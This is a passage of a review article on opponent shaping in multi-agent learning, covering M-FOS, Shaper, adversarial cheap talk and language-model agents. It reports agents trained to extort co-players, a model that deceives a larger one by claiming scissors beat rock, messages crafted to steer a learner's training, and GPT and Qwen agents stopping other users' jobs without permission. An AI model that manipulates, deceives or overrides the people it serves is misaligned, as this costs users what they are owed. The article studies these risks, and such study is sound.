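Shaper achieved this in a way that the matrix games do not allow, which was more like controlling what its co-player could try than like reciprocity. In the first 20 or so episodes, it picked up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins, which left mostly Cooperate coins for its co-player. The co-player earned reward while carrying these and learned to prefer them. By the end, about 60% of the co-player's coins and 40% of Shaper's were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for independent learners.

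The choice of optimiser again affected the results. The M-FOS figures for the grid games come from evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered networks and move towards those that score well. When Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO instead, it earned 7.42 in IPD in the Matrix and its co-player earned 7.28, little better than naive learning. They suspect that M-FOS could represent strategies as good as Shaper's, but that its two-part design makes those strategies harder to find.

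They ran these experiments with *Pax*, UCL DARK's software for multi-agent experiments. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library that speeds up such research by running whole simulations on graphics processors, includes the "in the Matrix" games under the name STORM.

### Problems with the Coin Game

Khan and colleagues, who include Lu, also concluded that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. By the end of training, a shaping agent is an expert at moving around the grid, while each new co-player starts from nothing. The expert can take every coin first, leaving the co-player too little reward to learn anything, and the expert's high score then looks like successful shaping. Khan and colleagues changed the co-players' view of the grid so that each saw itself at the centre, and checked that they could still learn against a trained agent.

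The other problem is that the current position often reveals what happened earlier. For instance, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, one of the agents has almost certainly just gone for the other's coin. An agent can therefore punish defection without memory, and the memoryless Good Shepherd scored higher than Shaper. For these reasons, M-FOS's result of 44.26 in the earlier paper is weak evidence of long-term shaping, although Lu and colleagues found that the PPO learner began to pick up more coins of its own colour.

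### Unfamiliar co-players

In large games, M-FOS and Shaper don't need access to a co-player's parameters, but they must first train against similar learners. Willi describes this as a trade-off in his thesis: LOLA and COLA can shape a co-player they haven't trained against if they have access to its parameters, whereas Shaper has to learn the co-player's learning dynamics beforehand.

Khan and colleagues trained shaping agents against naive learners and then paired them with each other in IPD in the Matrix. Two Shapers earned 16.48 each, less than either Shaper or its co-player had earned in training. When Shaper played M-FOS, they earned only 7.32 and 5.08 respectively, about what two naive learners get. With the Good Shepherd, Shaper earned 28.61 and its partner 20.23, so pairing two different shaping agents does not always lead to low scores. None of these agents updated its weights during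 the match, and they might do better if they trained together.

### More than two players

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended Shaper to four games with three to five players. In their IPD, defecting always earns a player 1 more, and each co-player who cooperates adds 2. In Snowdrift, one person has to clear a road that everyone uses. Tragedy of the Commons and Stag Hunt pay off only if enough players cooperate, which in most versions means a majority. The researchers placed one or more Shapers among naive learners and compared Shaper with LOLA.

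A single Shaper usually raised the group's total reward more than LOLA did, and it exploited its co-players in every three-player game. The benefit shrank as groups grew, until neither method reliably improved on naive learning. The games that need a majority were the hardest, presumably because one agent can influence only a small part of what each other agent experiences. The chance of reaching the required number of cooperators also mattered. The Tragedy of the Commons needs three cooperators with either four or five players, and players choosing at random reach that number 31% of the time with four and 50% with five.

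Adding Shapers raised total reward in Snowdrift, because the Shapers coordinated on which naive learner would do the shovelling. In the IPD, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers, and fell when they became the majority and exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, two Shapers in a group of three coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed to coordinate.

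Souly and colleagues trained the Shapers in fixed teams and selected the most successful teams for the next generation. This should favour Shapers that work well with their own teammates, so the results may overstate how well Shapers perform with unfamiliar Shapers.

A later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids the meta-game. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it handles continuous actions, partial views of the environment and more than two agents. It adds one term to an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. The term makes an agent favour actions that benefit a co-player if their past interaction has gone better than expected for the agent, and actions that harm the co-player if it has gone worse. The agent doesn't need long practice trials, but unlike M-FOS and Shaper, it needs an estimate of what benefits each co-player.

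## What does this work mean for cooperative AI and multi-agent safety?

Willi and his co-authors give practical reasons for studying opponent shaping, but only briefly, in the introductions to technical papers. In *COLA*, Willi and colleagues write that learning algorithms deployed in the real world must be able to cooperate and to entice others to cooperate, using strategies such as tit-for-tat. Khan and colleagues warn that ordinary learning methods could have disastrous results in situations like pollution and international arms races. They write that agents trained this way would not learn that cooperating makes them better off even if a co-player gains more, and that others could extort them.

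These are arguments for giving agents the ability to shape how others learn. M-FOS agents used the same ability to extort their co-players, so whether shaping improves safety depends on the shaping agent's goals and the agents it interacts with.

### Cooperation or extortion

Christian Schroeder de Witt, a co-author of M-FOS, discussed this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's October 2022 article on the method. He thanks Willi and others for comments, but this does not show that Willi shares his conclusions.

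Schroeder de Witt argues that shaping can produce either cooperation or extortion, because a shaping agent pursues only its own payoff. He compares M-FOS with people in experiments reviewed by Milinski, where a significant minority of players were generous under equal incentives but switched to extortion when offered extra rewards. M-FOS extorted its co-players without any extra reward, and he infers that highly intelligent future agents might extort others by default. That inference goes well beyond the evidence, because M-FOS had no objective except its own payoff, and its behaviour is weak evidence of how systems trained for other purposes would act.

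He also defends publishing the method. He argues that M-FOS shows naive learning and LOLA are unsafe to deploy, and that researchers should disclose such weaknesses early, as security specialists do with software flaws. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually patch a reported flaw, while the article offers no tested protection for naive learners. Still, M-FOS had worked only in small games, so publishing it probably gave little help to anyone wanting to exploit a real system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS as a case study and credits it with robust shaping in simple and complex games. The evidence for complex games is weaker than this suggests, since it comes from the Coin Game.

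One of several defences Schroeder de Witt proposes is to punish an extorter by accepting a worse result until it relents, as some human players do. Against the example extortion strategy described earlier, switching to constant defection would lower the extorter's score three times as much as the co-player's. But punishment only helps if the extorter can still change its behaviour, because against a fixed policy the punisher keeps getting the worse result. None of the other learning algorithms that M-FOS faced punished it this way.

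A co-player could also refuse to deal with an extorter or report it to a trusted enforcement agency. It would first have to recognise the extortion, which may take a while because an extorter that usually returns cooperation can look like a careless cooperator. Developers could instead train their agents against M-FOS or adopt M-FOS themselves. Schroeder de Witt warns that this could lead to ever more expensive learning algorithms and worsen inequality in access to AI.

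### Would a world of M-FOS agents cooperate?

Milinski argues that extortion limits its own spread among people because extorters defect against each other, with an estimated limit of about 40% of the population. Schroeder de Witt puts the figure for M-FOS at 0% because M-FOS agents cooperate in self-play, and concludes that a world full of them would be "maximally pro-social".

The evidence for this is that M-FOS agents cooperated almost completely when they trained together on a shared schedule. Independent developers may not use the same schedule, or even the same optimiser. When Khan and colleagues paired shaping agents that had not trained together, some pairs did well and others did little better than naive learners.

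The 0% figure also applies only once everyone uses M-FOS. Until then, M-FOS agents would extort the naive learners they meet, and the profits would encourage more people to adopt M-FOS. Cooperation between M-FOS agents would remove the limit that Milinski describes, since they would lose nothing by meeting each other.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges part of the difficulty. He asks whether M-FOS agents could settle into bad equilibria with each other, and notes that nobody can normally dictate a co-player's learning algorithm. He suggests M-FOS as a possible industry standard where someone can dictate it, perhaps in autonomous driving. Hammond, Chan and colleagues, including Foerster and Khan, are more sceptical of such remedies in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They write that measures relying on a common learning algorithm, or on changing agents' objectives, are unlikely to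 help when self-interested private developers build agents independently. They also call it unrealistic to assume that other agents learn in the same way, and recommend testing agents against diverse co-players.

### Rewarding everyone's results

The M-FOS researchers removed the extortion by rewarding M-FOS for the average result of all players. With this new objective, M-FOS steered every co-player they tested towards constant mutual cooperation.

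In the IPD, a naive learner gains a lot from this change, but the owner of the M-FOS agent gives up about half a point a round. A self-interested owner therefore has no reason to make the change voluntarily, so Schroeder de Witt says that fair cooperation has to be ensured from outside, as a matter for policymakers and regulators. Khan and colleagues raise a different concern, that altering rewards to get cooperation blurs the line between solving a social dilemma and changing the game.

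An average of the players' results also leaves out everyone else. If the players are competing sellers, cooperation between them can mean higher prices for customers. Hammond and colleagues treat such collusion as a separate risk, and cite research finding that pricing algorithms raised German petrol stations' margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. So whether a shaping agent's cooperation is good for society depends partly on how it affects people outside the game.

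### Influencing a learner through messages

An agent can also influence a learner without playing against it. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) studied reinforcement learners that receive a message from another party along with their normal observations. The message does not affect the game or its rewards. The sender cannot hide anything from the learner, see its actions or read its parameters, and must always send the same message in the same situation. The researchers compare such messages to tags on the content that trains a recommendation system, or to orders placed far from the current price in a financial market.

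They proved that the messages have no effect on a learner that stores a separate table entry for every combination of situation and message, provided it starts out treating all messages alike. A neural network is vulnerable because an update for one situation can change its behaviour in others. In four simple tasks, including balancing a pole and a small version of the video game Breakout, senders trained to do harm greatly reduced the learners' rewards, while senders trained to help made them learn faster. In three of the tasks, a sender could also influence a learner during training so that later messages steered it towards a goal the sender chose.

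The researchers also proved that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, although the messages may slow it down. A sender that adapted during the learner's training but did not plan for the learner's long-term development had less success, because the learner came to ignore it. The successful senders had practised on huge numbers of new learners, more than eight million for pole-balancing. Such practice would be far harder with a large private system, so the experiments show a weakness in a type of learning rather than an immediate threat to deployed products.

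As a first defence, Lu and colleagues suggest removing inputs that outsiders might control. Deciding which inputs to remove requires knowledge of the application, because an outsider's messages can carry real information about the situation and so may look relevant. They also suggest checking for unusual inputs after training.

Messages can also help agents cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages raised cooperation among language models in a four-player Stag Hunt from 0% to 96.7%. Players in a Stag Hunt all do best when everyone cooperates, so they have little reason to mislead each other.

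### Shaping among language models

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet really transferred opponent shaping to language-model agents. Later that year, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi did so in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapting the approach of M-FOS and Shaper to gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters.

Both players were copies of this model, and each chose its move by producing a single word-like token. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, and the players updated on the same schedule as in the Shaper experiments. The co-player's prompt contained the rules and the last moves. The shaper's also contained a running count of each outcome so far, which gave it a simple memory of how the co-player was changing. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average rewards per round:

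| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, co-player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPD | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| IPD with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the ordinary IPD, the co-player ended up cooperating almost constantly with a shaper that almost always defected, even though the co-player would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper also succeeded against co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of earlier moves did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone.

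In the last game, the researchers gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, and both players cooperated. They had also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. But under that reward, the shaper gains by cooperating whatever the co-player does, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly how a shared reward can leave an agent open to exploitation. In its game Trust-and-Split, two models divide ten coins, each worth 10 to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other. Each player sees only its own hand. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If each player has the winning hand half the time, two players who always demand everything get five coins each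 and average 27.5 a round. They average 50 if the coins always go to the player who values them more.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the greedy result, although some models briefly did better early in training. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9 with each other. But when they played against greedy models, they got 17.5 and the greedy models got 50.6. The average-reward version of M-FOS may be less vulnerable, because it had to get selfish learners to cooperate, and unconditional generosity would not do that. Nobody seems to have tested it against another shaper trained to exploit it.

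Piche and colleagues then trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that help a co-player when past interaction has gone well. These models averaged 41.6 with each other. Against greedy models, they scored 26.2 and the greedy models 30.0, so they gave up much less than the unconditional cooperators. When the researchers trained a new model to do as well as possible against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, it learned to cooperate.

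The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. Training also requires information about the other agent's rewards, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. The trained model can play without this information.

### Does it matter that deployed models have fixed weights?

M-FOS and Shaper work by changing what a co-player learns, but most deployed language models do not update their weights during an interaction. This is a serious objection to applying the results to these models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the co-player did update every 20 rounds, using only its games with the shaper.

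The objection applies only to the agent being shaped. Souly and colleagues note that the shaper's weights stay fixed during a trial. A developer could therefore, in principle, train a shaper beforehand and deploy it unchanged.

Fixed weights also do not prevent ordinary exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they ran with fixed weights and little reasoning. The smaller model learned to take more of the coins. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. This isn't opponent shaping, because the larger model learned nothing, but the loss to its user is the same.

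A language model can also adapt to what it reads in a conversation without changing its weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether this kind of learning is enough for shaping. They first trained a small sequence model against many random IPD strategies. The model predicts and acts based on the whole game so far, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy and find the best reply within a 100-round game. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adapted.

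When two such extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative. In the main experiment, agents played half their games against another learner and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which. They also learned to cooperate. When the researchers told the agents at the start which kind of co-player they faced, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended in mutual defection. Both changes reduced the agents' need to adapt during a game, which left little for a co-player to shape.

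This is good evidence that fixed weights do not rule out shaping, but it comes from small models trained specifically on the IPD. Weis and colleagues expect the result to extend to large models because those also learn from context. However, the extortion depends on the extorted model seeking the most profitable reply to its co-player, and a large model trained to follow instructions or be fair may not do that.

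Developers may also retrain models on data from past interactions, as Garcia Segura and colleagues note, giving continually learning language models as an example. Retraining seems a weaker route for shaping because it could take months, and a developer would probably filter the data and mix one agent's conversations with those of many others. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a single shaper's benefit to the group already shrank as the group grew from three players to five. An agent that accounts for a large share of a model's training data would have more influence.

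### When every user has an agent

Agents acting for different users can also get poor results without any extortion. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five recent models in four simulated settings with a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Agents that could message each other did worse than the coordinator in every setting. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

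Many of the failures were practical, and the fixes described here did not require agents to shape each other's learning. As teams with the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In group bookings and food orders, a user's request nearly always reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent often had not read it yet. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

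In runs with the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent rewarded only for the group's total could learn to override individual users.

Adding a lead agent to direct the others also raised scores. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator. But a lead agent, like a shared reward, requires someone with the authority to impose it, and Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces may have no such lead.
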